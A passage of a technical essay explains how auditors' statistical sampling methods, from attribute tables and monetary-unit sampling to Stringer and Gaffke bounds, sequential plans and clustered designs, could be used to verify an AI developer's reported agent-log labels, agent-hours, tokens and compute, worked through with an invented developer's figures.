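A log with 5% wrong labels has about a 5% chance of passing under all three plans, but the plans differ in how often good logs fail. AICPA specifies a sample of 93 when the expected error rate is 1% and a sample of 181 when it is 2%. A log with exactly 2% wrong labels still has a 30% chance of failing under the larger plan.

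For an expected rate of 3%, the sample size rises to 361. The AICPA includes sizes like this for illustration and doesn't suggest that they are worth the cost in a test of controls. For a published AI figure, a sample this large is probably justified, because reading 361 sessions takes about 60 hours, which is little compared with the harm of wrongly announcing that a developer's labels failed an audit.

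The same problem occurs at stricter limits. With a sample of 299 records and a tolerable deviation rate of 1%, an assurer who allows no deviations will reject a log with a true deviation rate of 0.2% about 45% of the time.

### Ten million records or ten billion

Multiplying 0.95 by itself assumes that the deviation rate is the same at every draw. This is the binomial model, in which the chance of exactly *k* deviations among *n* records is

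P(*k*) = *n*! / (*k*! (*n* − *k*)!) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*)

The model would be exact if the assurer put each record back and could draw it again. In practice nobody reads the same session twice, so each draw slightly changes what is left. The exact model for this is the hypergeometric. If *D* of *N* records deviate, the chance of a clean sample is

P(0) = (*N* − *D*)/*N* × (*N* − *D* − 1)/(*N* − 1) × … × (*N* − *D* − *n* + 1)/(*N* − *n* + 1)

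If a log of 10 million sessions has 100,000 wrong labels, its error rate is 1%. After the assurer has drawn 298 correct labels, 100,000 of the remaining 9,999,702 are wrong, or 1.00003%, so the next draw has almost the same chance of finding an error as the first. In a log of only 100 sessions with five wrong labels, drawing 44 correct ones would raise the error rate among the rest from 5% to 9%, and the assurer would soon find an error.

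This is why log size matters only when the log is small. For a tolerable rate of 5%, an expected rate of 1% and 95% confidence, AICPA gives a sample of 45 for a population of 50, 64 for a population of 100, and 87 for a population of 500. The sample is 93 for both 5,000 and 100,000 records, and would still be 93 for ten million or ten billion. Even at a very strict tolerable rate of one in 47,000, which requires a sample of roughly 141,000, a log of 10 million needs only about 1,000 fewer sampled records than a log of 10 billion.

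When deviations are rare and the sample is large, the Poisson model is a good approximation and much easier to use. The chance of a clean sample becomes e^(−*np*), and the sample size needed for 95% confidence is 3.00 / *p*, whatever the population size. That is 60 records for a deviation rate of 5% and 300 for 1%, one more than the binomial model gives in each case. Conversely, a clean sample of *n* records shows with 95% confidence that the deviation rate is at most about 3/*n*.

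Population size matters when the limit is a number of records rather than a rate. To rule out 100 or more harmful actions with 95% confidence, an assurer has to examine almost 3% of the log, however long it is. That is about 295,000 actions out of 10 million, or 295 million out of 10 billion. Even if a developer's error rate stayed equally low, the number of harmful actions could grow a thousandfold as the log grew.

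All these formulas also assume that the assurer draws records individually from the whole list. Sessions that share a parent provide less information than the same number of unrelated sessions.

### Drawing and examining the records

The simplest method is to number the sessions and have a computer pick random numbers. Taking every 20,000th session from a random starting point usually works just as well, but the AICPA warns about patterns in the list. Its example is a construction payroll that lists each crew leader followed by nine workers, so a sample of every tenth name contains either only leaders or no leaders. Similarly, if an agent log listed each main agent followed by nine subagents, taking every 20,000th session would select either only main agents or only subagents. Random numbers avoid this problem and take no extra work.

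An assurer can start sampling before the quarter ends. The AICPA describes an auditor who has 10,000 invoices after ten months, expects another 2,500, and draws random numbers from 1 to 12,500. If the year ends with fewer invoices than expected, the auditor replaces any selected numbers that have no matching invoice. Invoices beyond the 12,500th, however, had no chance of being selected. Agent use has been growing fast, so an assurer should choose a high estimate of the final number of records.

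Some sessions in the sample will turn out to be unreadable. Under the PCAOB's rules, an auditor who cannot examine a selected item in a test of controls should ordinarily count it as a deviation. If the assurer drew a replacement instead, a developer could hide an embarrassing session by deleting it. That would be worse than counting a deviation when a disk failure has destroyed the record, harsh as that seems. If a selected number was never assigned to a session, the assurer can replace it after confirming that it was unused.

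The assurer can stop checking a sample once it can no longer pass. If the plan allows one deviation in 93 records and the second turns up at record 30, the log has failed even if the remaining 63 records have no deviations. The assurer may still want to read them to find out what is going wrong.

### From the sample to an upper limit

Suppose the assurer has read 300 of the invented developer's sessions and found two wrong labels. The best estimate of the deviation rate is 2/300, or 0.7%. The upper limit is higher, because a log with a higher deviation rate could easily have produced the same sample. It is the rate at which the assurer would have only a 5% chance of finding two or fewer wrong labels in 300 sessions.

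At a true rate of 2.1%, the chance of no deviations in 300 records is 0.2%, the chance of one is 1.1% and the chance of two is 3.5%. Together they make 4.8%, just under 5%, so the limit is very slightly below 2.1%. In general, for *k* deviations, the upper limit is the rate *p* that solves

P(0) + P(1) + … + P(*k*) = 1 − *C*

The Poisson model again gives a shortcut for calculating the upper limit on the deviation rate. At 95% confidence, the assurer divides 3.00 by the sample size if there are no deviations, 4.74 if there is one, 6.30 if there are two, and 7.75 if there are three. Two deviations in a sample of 300 give an upper limit of 6.30/300 = 2.1%.

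Auditors usually look the answer up. These upper limits at 95% confidence come from McGraw Hill's *Sample Evaluation Table for 5 Percent Risk of Overreliance*, a textbook reprint of AICPA figures:

| Sample size | No deviations | One | Two | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% | 7.7% | 10.2% | 16.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% | 6.2% | 10.3% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% | 2.1% | 3.5% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 1.0% | 1.3% | 2.1% |

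The first row matches an example from the PCAOB. With a tolerable rate of 5%, an auditor who finds no deviations in 60 items may accept the control, and one who finds two or more may conclude that the risk of a true rate above 5% is too high. Two deviations in 60 is a sample rate of 3.3%, but the upper limit is 10.2%. The PCAOB's example does not cover one deviation, for which the upper limit of 7.7% is also above the tolerable rate.

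The sample passes if the upper limit on the error rate does not exceed the tolerable rate. Two wrong labels in 300 easily pass at a tolerable rate of 5%. At a tolerable rate of 2%, they fail with 95% confidence but pass with 90%, where the upper limit is 1.8%. An assurer who chose the confidence level after seeing the result could therefore decide whether the sample passed.

The 95% confidence level describes how reliably the method fails a bad log. *Thematic Review Audit Sampling*, a study of seven large audit firms by the UK's Financial Reporting Council, describes auditors as taking it to mean a 95% probability that the balance is not materially misstated, which the calculation does not give. Suppose nine logs in ten had 5% wrong labels and the tenth had none. Samples of 59 would pass every good log and 4.8% of the bad ones, so about 30% of the logs that passed would be bad. How far to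 trust a log that passed also depends on how common bad logs are, which nobody yet knows for AI developers.

A developer may argue that a deviation was a one-off and should not count. Australia's Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (AUASB) allows auditors to treat a deviation as an anomaly only in "extremely rare circumstances", and only after extra work has made them highly certain that it does not affect the rest of the population. For a wrong label, that work could mean tracing the fault in the software and showing that it affected no other session.

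### Estimating the 26% itself

Limiting a small error rate takes few records. Estimating a share in the middle of the range takes many more, because samples differ more from one another when both answers are common. To estimate a share *s* within a margin *d* at 95% confidence, the usual formula is

*n* = 1.96² × *s*(1 − *s*) / *d*²

For the invented developer's 26%, a margin of three percentage points requires 3.84 × 0.26 × 0.74 / 0.03², or about 820 sessions. Cutting the margin to one point multiplies the sample by nine, to about 7,400 sessions.

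An assurer who ignored the developer's labels and classified sessions afresh would need samples of this size, such as 7,400 sessions for a one-point margin. But software can count all 10 million labels exactly, so the assurer only needs a sample to estimate how many are wrong. If 299 randomly drawn labels are all right, the assurer can be 95% confident that at most 1% of all the labels are wrong. Even if all those errors ran in the same direction, the true share would be within one point of the labelled share, between 25% and 27%.

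The advantage shrinks but doesn't disappear when there are errors. Suppose again that 5.2% of labels are wrong, half in each direction. The assurer can score each sampled session −1 for a wrongly applied label, +1 for a missing one and 0 for a correct one. The average score is the correction to the 26%. Estimating that correction within one percentage point takes 3.84 × 0.052 / 0.01², or about 2,000 sessions. All of this assumes that a reviewer can tell which label is right.

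### What audit firms do

Audit firms work with much smaller samples. *Insights into Large Audit Firm Sampling Policies* (Christensen, Elder and Glover, 2015) reports a survey of the sampling experts at the Big Four and two other international firms. For tests of controls, most of the firms that gave numbers used 90% or 95% confidence and tolerable rates between 5% and 10%, and planned for zero deviations. These settings give samples of 22 to 59 items. One firm went as low as 60% confidence with a tolerable rate of 10%, for which the formula gives nine items.

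Three of the six firms used statistical methods for controls. Five allowed haphazard selection, and only one of those five required a larger sample to make up for it.

If an assurer sampled 22 of the invented developer's sessions and found every label correct, up to 10% of all the labels could still be wrong at 90% confidence. The true AI-led share could then be anywhere from 16% to 36%, a range few readers would accept as confirming the figure.

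The firms use small samples because they combine several kinds of evidence. The FRC found that the seven British firms generally required 90% to 95% confidence for significant risks but only 33% to 50% for low ones. These levels applied to all the evidence together, including tests of controls and comparisons with expected amounts. However, audit teams sometimes relied on assurance from other procedures with little or no explanation, and some tested too few items to reach a conclusion. An assurer of agent logs has fewer independent sources of evidence, so the case for copying the firms' small samples is weaker.

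Auditors also do less sampling when software performs the control. The AICPA reasons that a program treats every transaction alike until someone changes it, so one test of each type of transaction can be enough if the company controls changes to its systems well. This reasoning holds for a program that adds up session durations. But a language model used as a monitor may well judge two nearly identical commands differently, so for sampling purposes it is more like a control performed by a person than one performed by ordinary software.

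### Enlarging a sample after a bad result

An assurer who finds one wrong label in a sample of 59 may want to check more. Two of the firms surveyed by Christensen and colleagues let the team double the sample and accept the control if no further deviations appear. Another firm typically does not expand the sample, because it expects to find more deviations.

This assurer would have stopped at 59 records if the first sample had been clean, so a bad log gets two chances to pass. A table for fixed samples doesn't account for this, because it assumes that the assurer would have read 118 records in any case. Its upper limit of about 4% for one deviation in 118 records therefore makes the result look better than it is.

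If exactly 5% of the labels are wrong, the log passes the first sample of 59 about 4.85% of the time. Otherwise the assurer reads another 59, which are clean 4.85% of the time, adding 4.6 percentage points. The total risk of accepting the log is about 9.5%, nearly double the stated 5%. If the assurer extends the sample only when the first 59 contain exactly one deviation, the risk is 5.6%, slightly above the stated 5%. An assurer who kept drawing fresh samples until one came up clean would eventually pass any log.

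A less obvious version is to move along the published table, from 59 records with no deviations to 93 with one, 124 with two, 153 with three and 181 with four, stopping as soon as the log passes. Each entry alone is valid at 95% confidence, but using them in sequence gives a log with 5% wrong labels a 12% chance of passing. AICPA tells auditors not to use its fixed-size tables this way. The *Financial Audit Manual* (2001) from GAO, which audits the US federal government, required auditors to consult a statistician before expanding a sample or continuing after too many deviations. GAO's *Financial Audit Manual Volume 1* (2026) still calls for a specialist where a sample involves complex statistical concepts.

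Extending a sample is legitimate if the plan provided for it from the start. AICPA gives a four-stage plan for a tolerable rate of 5% and 90% confidence:

| Records read so far | Accept if total deviations are | Continue at | Reject at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 1 to 3 | 4 |
| 101 | 1 or fewer | 2 or 3 | 4 |
| 152 | 2 or fewer | 3 | 4 |
| 203 | 3 or fewer | – | 4 |

A single sample with no errors would need only 45 records at this confidence level. The staged plan starts with 50 because its later stages give a log more chances to pass. A log with 5% wrong labels passes at the first stage 7.7% of the time and at a later stage another 2.1%, so the total stays just under 10%.

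The plan also requires less reading on average when the log is good. At a true deviation rate of 0.5%, AICPA puts the average number of records at 65, compared with 77 for a fixed sample that allows one deviation, but an unlucky assurer may have to read 203. Some auditors give up after the second stage if they have found two or three deviations, because another 102 records may not be worth the effort. Giving up early makes the test stricter, so it doesn't reduce the stated confidence.

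Other plans let an assurer check the result after every record but require a somewhat larger sample. Whichever plan the assurer picks, readers of a published conclusion cannot tell whether a second stage was planned or improvised. The assurer could resolve this by filing the plan with a regulator, or publishing it, before drawing the first record.

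## Monetary-unit sampling for agent-hours, tokens and compute

If an assurer checks the recorded durations of 299 random sessions and finds no errors, it can be 95% confident that at most 1% of the hypothetical developer's 10 million sessions, or 100,000, have a wrong duration. 100,000 such sessions would account for fewer than 1,700 of the reported 5 million agent-hours if they lasted one minute each, but for 1.4 million if they were 14-hour overnight sessions.

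Monetary-unit sampling solves this problem by drawing hours instead of sessions. Auditors developed it for accounts, where every recorded dollar has the same chance of selection and the auditor examines the whole invoice or balance that contains a selected dollar. The AICPA calls the method probability-proportional-to-size sampling. In an agent log, hours replace dollars, and the auditor examines the whole session that contains a selected hour.

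In the overnight example, the bad sessions contain 28% of all recorded hours. A random sample of 60 hours has about a three-in-a-billion chance of missing every bad session, compared with 55% for a random sample of 60 sessions.

### Drawing hours from the log

Suppose the assurer would accept an overstatement of up to 5% of the total, or 250,000 hours, wants 95% confidence, and expects no errors. The sampling interval is the tolerable error divided by 3.00, the Poisson factor for a sample without deviations:

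250,000 / 3.00 = 83,333 hours

Dividing 5,000,000 by 83,333 gives 60 selections. The assurer then picks a random starting point between 0 and 83,333 hours, say 20,000, and has software add up the recorded durations session by session. This is the stretch of the list where the running total reaches 20,000:

| Session | Recorded hours | Running total | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 19,996.0 | No |
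| B | 3.0 | 19,999.0 | No |
| C | 0.2 | 19,999.2 | No |
| D | 8.0 | 20,007.2 | Yes |

The next selection is the session that contains the 103,333-hour point, and selections continue every 83,333 hours to the end of the list. A half-hour session has about one chance in 167,000 of selection, and a 14-hour session has about one in 6,000. Recording the log in seconds instead of hours makes no difference, because the total becomes 18 billion seconds and the interval 300 million, which still gives 60 selections. Shuffling the sessions beforehand removes any pattern in the list that might coincide with the interval.

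The AICPA lists several practical advantages of monetary-unit sampling: the auditor does not need to estimate how much the amounts vary, large items automatically receive more attention, and selection can begin before the period ends. An assurer who fixed the interval in July could select sessions as they accumulated. If the quarter's total turned out to be 6 million hours, the same interval would produce 72 selections instead of 60.

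### Taintings and the projected error

The assurer now works out the correct duration of each selected session from other evidence, such as step times and the computing clusters' job records. Suppose 58 of the 60 durations are right. In one of the other two sessions, which lasted three hours, the agent was answering questions from outside customers, so none of those hours belong in the research total. In the other, session D, the agent spent two of the eight recorded hours waiting for a researcher, and the invented developer's rules exclude that time.

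Tainting is the error in a record divided by its recorded amount. The customer session has a tainting of 3/3, or 100%, and session D has a tainting of 2/8, or 25%. Since each selection represents an interval of 83,333 hours, the assurer multiplies each tainting by the interval:

| Session | Recorded | Correct | Tainting | Projected overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer session | 3 hours | 0 hours | 100% | 83,333 hours |
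| Session D | 8 hours | 6 hours | 25% | 20,833 hours |
| Total | | | | 104,167 hours |

The projected overstatement is about 104,000 hours, or 2.1% of the reported total, although the two sessions contain only five wrong hours between them. A three-minute customer session would also have added 83,333 hours, because sessions that short are so unlikely to be selected that finding a bad one suggests there are many more.

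### The upper limit

The projection is the best estimate, but another sample of 60 might have contained more errors or none. To allow for this, the AICPA uses Poisson factors for 95% confidence of 3.00 for no errors, 4.75 for one and 6.30 for two. The first error therefore raises the factor by 1.75 and the second by a further 1.55. The assurer ranks the errors by tainting so that the largest tainting gets the largest increase.

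| Component | Calculation | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Allowance with no errors | 3.00 × 83,333 | 250,000 |
| Customer session | 1.75 × 100% × 83,333 | 145,833 |
| Session D | 1.55 × 25% × 83,333 | 32,292 |
| Upper limit | | 428,125 |

The upper limit is about 428,000 hours, or 8.6% of the reported total. This exceeds the tolerable 250,000 hours, so the assurer cannot accept the total. The result does not show that the developer overstated its hours by 8.6%, or even by 5%, because about 324,000 of the 428,000 hours are an allowance for the small size of the sample.

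This plan fails if the sample contains any overstatement, because the upper limit for a sample without errors already equals the tolerable 250,000 hours. An assurer who expects some errors should start with a larger sample. The AICPA allows auditors to take the size from the tables for attribute sampling, which give 181 selections for a tolerable rate of 5% and an expected rate of 2%. If those 181 selections included three sessions with a tainting of 100% and three with 25%, the projected overstatement would again be 2.1%, but the upper limit would be about 243,000 hours, so the assurer could accept the total.

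The developer can also correct its figure. Lowering the total by the projected 104,000 hours would not be enough, because about 324,000 hours of possible overstatement would remain. But if the developer found and removed 200,000 hours of other customer sessions from its research log, the upper limit would fall to about 228,000 hours, and the assurer could accept a total of 4.8 million hours.

### How reliable the Stringer bound is

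This way of combining taintings is known as the Stringer bound, after the auditor who introduced it in 1963. Pap and van Zuijlen (2000), in *Modified Stringer bounds*, write it in essentially this form:

upper limit = *p*(0) + [*p*(1) − *p*(0)] × *t*₁ + [*p*(2) − *p*(1)] × *t*₂ + …

Here *t*₁ is the largest tainting, *t*₂ is the next largest, and *p*(*k*) is the upper limit from attribute sampling when *k* of the sampled records are wrong. The result is a fraction of the reported total. Using exact binomial limits instead of the Poisson factors changes the result of the worked example from 8.6% to 8.3%.

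If every tainting is either 0 or 100%, the formula reduces to an ordinary attribute limit, whose confidence level is well established. Partial errors are harder to handle. *Bounds for monetary-unit sampling in auditing*, by Berger, Chiodini and Zenga, reviews simulations in which the Stringer bound covered the true error at least as often as its stated confidence level requires, and frequently more often. The paper's own simulations agree. Auditors who use the bound may therefore reject acceptable totals.

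For large samples, Pap and van Zuijlen give the true confidence level as Φ(*r* × *z*), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function, *z* is the normal value for the stated confidence (1.645 for 95%), and *r* depends on the taintings and is never below 1. Suppose 95% of the recorded hours are correct, 4% are in sessions overstated by a quarter, and 1% are in sessions that should not count at all. Then *r* is about 1.17, and the true confidence level for a stated 95% is about 97%.

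Below 50% confidence, *z* is negative and the same formula overstates the auditor's confidence. In this example, a stated confidence of 33% is really about 30%. This could matter in practice, because the FRC found British audit firms requiring confidence levels as low as 33% for low-risk balances, although they required that level from all their evidence together. It would not affect an assurer who works at 95%.

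The guarantee is much weaker for small samples. Pap and van Zuijlen cite a proof that, under certain conditions, the Stringer bound's true confidence level is at least the stated level raised to the power *n* + 1. For 60 selections at 95%, that minimum is 0.95⁶¹, or about 4%, which is too low to be useful. *Towards Practical Mean Bounds for Small Samples* (2021) still listed the bound among those that perform well but have no proof at the confidence levels auditors normally use. The case for using it at 95% therefore depends on simulations and the large-sample result.

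One option for assurers who want a proven guarantee is the "all or nothing" method, which Pap and van Zuijlen show has the right confidence level at any sample size. It counts each selected dollar as entirely right or entirely wrong, so a dollar from an item with a tainting of 25% has a 25% chance of counting as an error. With dollars, the auditor has to decide this by a random draw, because nobody can say which dollars in an invoice are wrong.

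The lottery is unnecessary with agent-hours. The 20,000-hour point falls 48 minutes into session D. If the agent was working at that moment, the sample contains one error and the upper limit is 4.75 × 83,333, or about 396,000 hours. If it was waiting for the researcher, the sample contains two errors and the limit is 525,000 hours. The assurer has to check only one moment in each session, which could save a lot of work, but the result depends more on luck.

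The other option is Gaffke's bound, which Norbert Gaffke proposed in 2005. To find an upper limit at 95% confidence, the assurer adds one imaginary tainting of 100% to the sample, averages all the taintings many times, each time with new random weights that sum to one, and takes the value that 95% of the averages stay below. Learned-Miller and Thomas (2019), in *A New Confidence Interval for the Mean of a Bounded Random Variable*, rediscovered the method and conjectured that it was valid. *On the Order-Conditional Optimality of Gaffke's Bound* (2026) presents its validity as a theorem. *Gaffke's confidence interval for the mean of bounded data is inadmissible* (2026) proves that its confidence level approaches the stated one as samples grow. It also shows that a better rule exists in principle, but does not obtain a generally useful tighter interval from it.

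For the two errors in the worked example, Gaffke's bound is about 8.1%, or 405,000 hours, so the assurer would still reject the total. The bound helps more when there are many small errors. If ten of the 60 selected sessions were each overstated by 10%, Gaffke's upper limit would be about 6.5%, compared with 7.3% for the Stringer bound. *Exact, narrow and fast* (2026) provides free software for the calculation.

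The theorem requires independent draws. If the expected tainting differs between draws, the stated confidence applies only to the smallest expectation, so the average could exceed the upper limit more often than the assurer intended. Selecting one hour from each successive interval of a chronological log could cause this problem, for instance if September's records were worse than July's. Drawing sixty independent random points between 0 and 5 million hours would avoid it.

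Berger and colleagues propose another bound, based on empirical likelihood, and find it less conservative than Stringer's. But they note that it cannot be calculated when the sample contains no errors. This is a serious limitation for an assurer who plans for a clean sample.

### Tokens and computing power

Tokens can be sampled the same way as hours. A session that uses 800,000 tokens is 16 times as likely to be selected as one that uses 50,000. Software counts tokens exactly, so errors are more likely to come from counting the same tokens twice or including tokens that served another purpose.

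The natural unit for computing power is the chip-hour, which is one AI chip running for one hour. Suppose the invented developer also reports 10 million chip-hours of research. With the same 5% limit and 95% confidence, the interval is 166,667 chip-hours. A training run on 2,000 chips for five days would use 240,000 chip-hours, which is more than the interval, so the assurer is certain to select it. Under the AICPA's method, an item at least as large as the interval needs no projection or allowance for sampling risk. If 24,000 of the run's chip-hours were for customers, the assurer would add 24,000 to the upper limit.

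The same method can check a reported share of computing power. Anthropic counted about 6% of its computing power for AI research and development in one week of July as safety work. If an assurer drew 60 random chip-hours from that 6% and found that all were safety work, it could be 95% confident that at most 5% of the safety portion was misclassified. The true share would then be at least 5.7%, provided the company's total was right. Any safety work recorded under other headings would make the true share higher.

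### Hours that the log understates

Selection by recorded size is good at finding overstatement because inflating a session's recorded size makes it more likely to be selected. A six-minute session logged as 100 hours is 1,000 times as likely to be selected as it would be if logged correctly. A 100-hour session logged as six minutes has only a one in 833,000 chance of selection, and a session logged as zero hours or missing from the log has no chance.

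Understatements also violate the Stringer bound's assumption that taintings lie between 0 and 100%. A 100-hour session recorded as six minutes, for example, has a tainting of −99,900%. Berger and colleagues describe the Stringer offset bound, a variant that calculates the usual limit from the overstatements and then subtracts the average understatement. This works for moderate errors. If the worked sample also contained a six-hour session recorded as four hours, its tainting would be −50%, and the upper limit would fall from about 428,000 hours to 386,000. But a single session with a tainting of −99,900% would lower the limit by 83 million hours, which makes no sense for a total of 5 million.

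As with the AI-led share, a developer could gain from an error in either direction. It might inflate the total to please investors, or lower it to persuade a regulator that people can keep up with supervising the agents. Monetary-unit sampling alone would protect an assurer well against an inflated total but poorly against a lowered one.

The AICPA advises auditors to consider a separate test if understatement is a significant concern. For agent-hours, the assurer could draw a sample from another source, such as the computing clusters' job records, and check whether the corresponding hours appear in the agent log. Software can also compare every session's recorded duration with the times of its first and last steps.

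Another way to look for understatement is to measure each session's size by the longest time it could have run, such as the time from its start until its machine shut down. *Dollar-unit sampling and “taint”*, a set of notes on the method, defines size as an upper bound on an item's value. The recorded amount serves as that bound when the concern is overstatement. If the sessions' maximum times added up to 10 million hours, 120 clean selections would limit the understatement to 250,000 hours. The method needs twice the sample because the tolerable error is now only 2.5% of the total from which the assurer draws.

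### Difference and ratio estimation

Difference and ratio estimation treat overstatements and understatements alike. The assurer draws sessions at random, usually without regard to their length, and compares each session's recorded duration with its correct duration. Difference estimation projects the average error per session, while ratio estimation projects the ratio of correct hours to recorded hours.

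Suppose 500 random sessions from the invented developer's log total 300 recorded hours, but the correct total is 294. The average overstatement is 6/500 of an hour per session, and multiplying it by 10 million sessions gives 120,000 hours. The ratio of correct to recorded hours is 98%, which implies an overstatement of 2% of the log's 5 million recorded hours, or 100,000 hours. The estimates differ because the sampled sessions averaged 36 minutes, while sessions in the whole log average 30. If errors tend to grow with session length, the ratio gives the better estimate.

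Both methods are unreliable when errors are rare, because they estimate sampling risk from the variation among the errors in the sample. If the sample contains no errors, the formula gives an allowance of zero, as if the assurer had checked the entire log. The AICPA reports a suggested minimum of 20 to 50 differences. Finding that many would take about 2,000 to 5,000 sessions if 1% of sessions had a wrong duration, or 100 to 250 if 20% did.

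The upper limit can be far too low when a few sessions have large errors. Suppose one session in 500 is overstated by five hours, for a total of 100,000 hours across the log. A random sample of 500 sessions would contain none of the overstated sessions 37% of the time, and the upper limit would then be zero. A stated 95% upper limit would therefore be too low more than a third of the time. Berger and colleagues cite several studies that found limits failing more often than stated in real accounting data and simulations, because most items have no error and a few have large ones.

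An auditor can also estimate total hours without the recorded durations, by multiplying the average correct duration in a sample by the total number of sessions, but this is inefficient for agent logs. If durations averaged half an hour with a standard deviation of two hours, estimating the total within 5% at 95% confidence would require a sample of about 25,000 sessions.

Monetary-unit sampling is better when most recorded durations are correct and the main concern is overstatement. Difference or ratio estimation is better when small errors are common, for example because the software adds a little idle time to many sessions.

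### Stopping at any time

After the worked sample fails, the assurer may want to extend it. The AICPA describes halving the interval and keeping the same random start, which gives 120 selections including the original 60. If the 60 new selections contain no errors, the upper limit falls to about 214,000 hours and the total passes. But as in attribute sampling, an unplanned extension increases the risk of accepting a bad log. If exactly 5% of the hours are wrong, all in sessions that should not count at all, allowing this one extension raises the chance of acceptance from 4.6% to 5.3%.

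Election auditors faced a similar problem. Stark (2008), in *Conservative Statistical Post-Election Audits*, observed that earlier methods calculated how many precincts officials had to recount to find at least one error if there were enough errors to change the winner. Those methods included no rule for what to do when a recount turned up a few small errors, as recounts routinely do. Stark's procedure assumes the announced outcome is wrong and enlarges the sample until the evidence rules this out or officials have recounted every ballot. This keeps the chance of confirming a wrong outcome below a limit set in advance.

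*Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (Shekhar, Xu and colleagues, 2023) extends this idea to accounts. Its method produces a confidence sequence, a series of intervals with one after each examined item. With 95% confidence, every interval in the series contains the true error, so an auditor can check the result after each item and stop once the interval is narrow enough, without weakening the guarantee.

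The calculation works like a series of bets. To test whether the invented developer overstated its hours by 5% or more, the assurer starts with an imaginary stake of 1. After each selection with tainting *t*, the assurer multiplies the stake by

1 + λ × (0.05 − *t*)

where λ is the size of the bet. If the true overstatement is 5% or more, the stake does not grow on average, and a result known as Ville's inequality puts the chance that it ever reaches 20 at no more than 1/20. Once the stake reaches 20, the assurer can therefore reject an overstatement of 5% or more with 95% confidence.

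The largest possible bet is λ = 1/0.95. Each clean selection then increases the stake by 5.3%, and the stake reaches 20 after 59 clean selections, the same number as in attribute sampling. But one selection with a tainting of 100% would permanently reduce the stake to zero. With a safer bet half as large, each clean selection adds 2.6%, the customer session halves the stake, and session D reduces it by 10.5%.

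With this smaller bet, the assurer needs 116 selections if there are no errors, and could accept the total after 149 if the only errors are the two from the worked example. Being able to stop at any time therefore requires a larger sample when the log is clean, but it lets the assurer continue the audit after two early errors.

Shekhar and colleagues improve on this simple version. They test every possible error rate at once, and the rates whose stakes have not reached 20 form the interval. They also use earlier results to adjust each bet's size, and they account for auditors not examining the same item twice. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) applies confidence sequences to errors in data labels and caps bets at 90% of the largest safe amount so that a single bad result cannot wipe out the stake.

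In practice, coverage tends to exceed the guaranteed level. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) tested a different type of confidence sequence in 1,000 simulated runs per setting. Coverage met or exceeded the target in every setting and was 99.8% when the target was 99%.

### Using predictions about which records are wrong

Shekhar and colleagues also show how auditors can use predictions, which they call side information. For an agent log, software might estimate the idle fraction of each session from the gaps between steps. Machine ratings could similarly serve as predictions of labels.

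Ideally, an auditor would select each item with a probability proportional to its actual amount of error. Every selection would then give the same estimate of the total error. The auditor doesn't know the errors in advance, but if a prediction of the fraction of each item in error is always within a known percentage of the truth, the auditor can multiply it by the item's recorded amount and select in proportion to the result.

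Predictions rarely come with such a guarantee. When they don't, Shekhar and colleagues still select sessions by recorded amount and use the predictions only to correct the estimate. If the selected session has a higher predicted error than the average for that draw, the sample probably overstates the error in the log, so the correction lowers the estimate. The correction averages zero, so bad predictions do not invalidate the interval. The weight on the predictions is set from the results so far, and it is close to zero if the predictions are uncorrelated with the actual errors.

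The experiments support these claims, though they use small, artificial sets of errors. In the main simulations, large items were on average 10 to 1,000 times the size of small ones, and the goal was an interval no wider than five percentage points at 95% confidence. Over 500 trials, selection by size needed far fewer items than equal-probability selection, especially when only a few items were large. Equal-probability selection required the auditor to check every item when used without an additional rule based on the amounts still unexamined.

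Predictions within 10% of the truth reduced the work further. In a separate simulation with 200 items, 40 of them large, less reliable predictions also helped, and they saved more work when they correlated more closely with the errors.

Shekhar and colleagues also tested the method on records of house sales in King County, Washington State, treating the sale prices as reported amounts. They generated errors with a machine-learning model, then trained two simpler models to predict them. The correlations between predicted and actual errors were 0.71 and 0.82. Selection by size again needed far fewer items than equal-probability selection, and the more accurate predictions saved more work.

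These results are probably a poor guide to how much an assurer would save on a real agent log. The simulated populations had about 200 items, so avoiding repeat selections mattered, but it would make almost no difference among 10 million sessions. The simulations also overstated whole groups of items by 40% to 50%, while most sessions in a well-kept log would have no error. The method counts understatements as errors but assumes that no error exceeds the recorded amount, so a 100-hour session recorded as six minutes would violate that assumption.

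## Nested sessions, unequal groups and rare events

The sampling plans described so far treat a log as a list of separate records, but the records in a real agent log are grouped. Actions belong to sessions, subagents' sessions belong to a parent agent's session, and a few people and projects may produce much of the activity. A simple random sample, in which every record has the same chance of selection, is still valid for such a log, but it can waste a lot of reading time and miss small groups that matter.

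Suppose an assurer draws 2,000 actions at random from the invented developer's 10 million sessions. Almost every action will come from a different session, so the assurer has to understand nearly 2,000 sessions to judge one action in each. Judging 50 actions in each of 40 sessions takes far less work, but those 2,000 actions provide much less information.

### Actions from the same session

Actions in one session share a request, a model and a set of files. If an agent misread its instructions at the start, many of its later actions may be wrong for that one reason. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how alike actions in the same session are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than actions from different sessions, and 1 if all the actions in a session are alike. Suppose 1% of all actions are deviations and ρ is 0.2. If one action in a session is a deviation, the chance that another action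 from that session is also a deviation is 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.99, or about 21%.

For an assurer who judges *m* actions from each session, the design effect is

1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

The design effect is the factor by which the variance of the estimate exceeds that of the same number of independent actions. With 50 actions from each session and a within-session correlation of 0.2, it is 1 + 49 × 0.2 = 10.8. The 2,000 actions from 40 sessions give about as much precision as 2,000 / 10.8, or 185, independent actions. Reading more actions from the same sessions would add almost nothing, because 40 sessions can never give more precision than 40 / 0.2 = 200 independent actions.

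The best number of actions per session depends on what each part of the work costs. Suppose the assurer needs ten minutes to understand a session and one more minute for each action judged, and has 50 hours:

| Actions per session | Sessions opened | Actions judged | Equivalent independent actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 272 | 272 | 272 |
| 6 | 187 | 1,122 | 561 |
| 20 | 100 | 2,000 | 417 |
| 50 | 50 | 2,500 | 231 |

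The optimal number of actions to judge per session is √[(*a*/*b*) × (1 − ρ)/ρ], where *a* is the time to understand a session, *b* is the time to judge an action, and ρ is the correlation between actions in the same session. Here that is √40, or about six.

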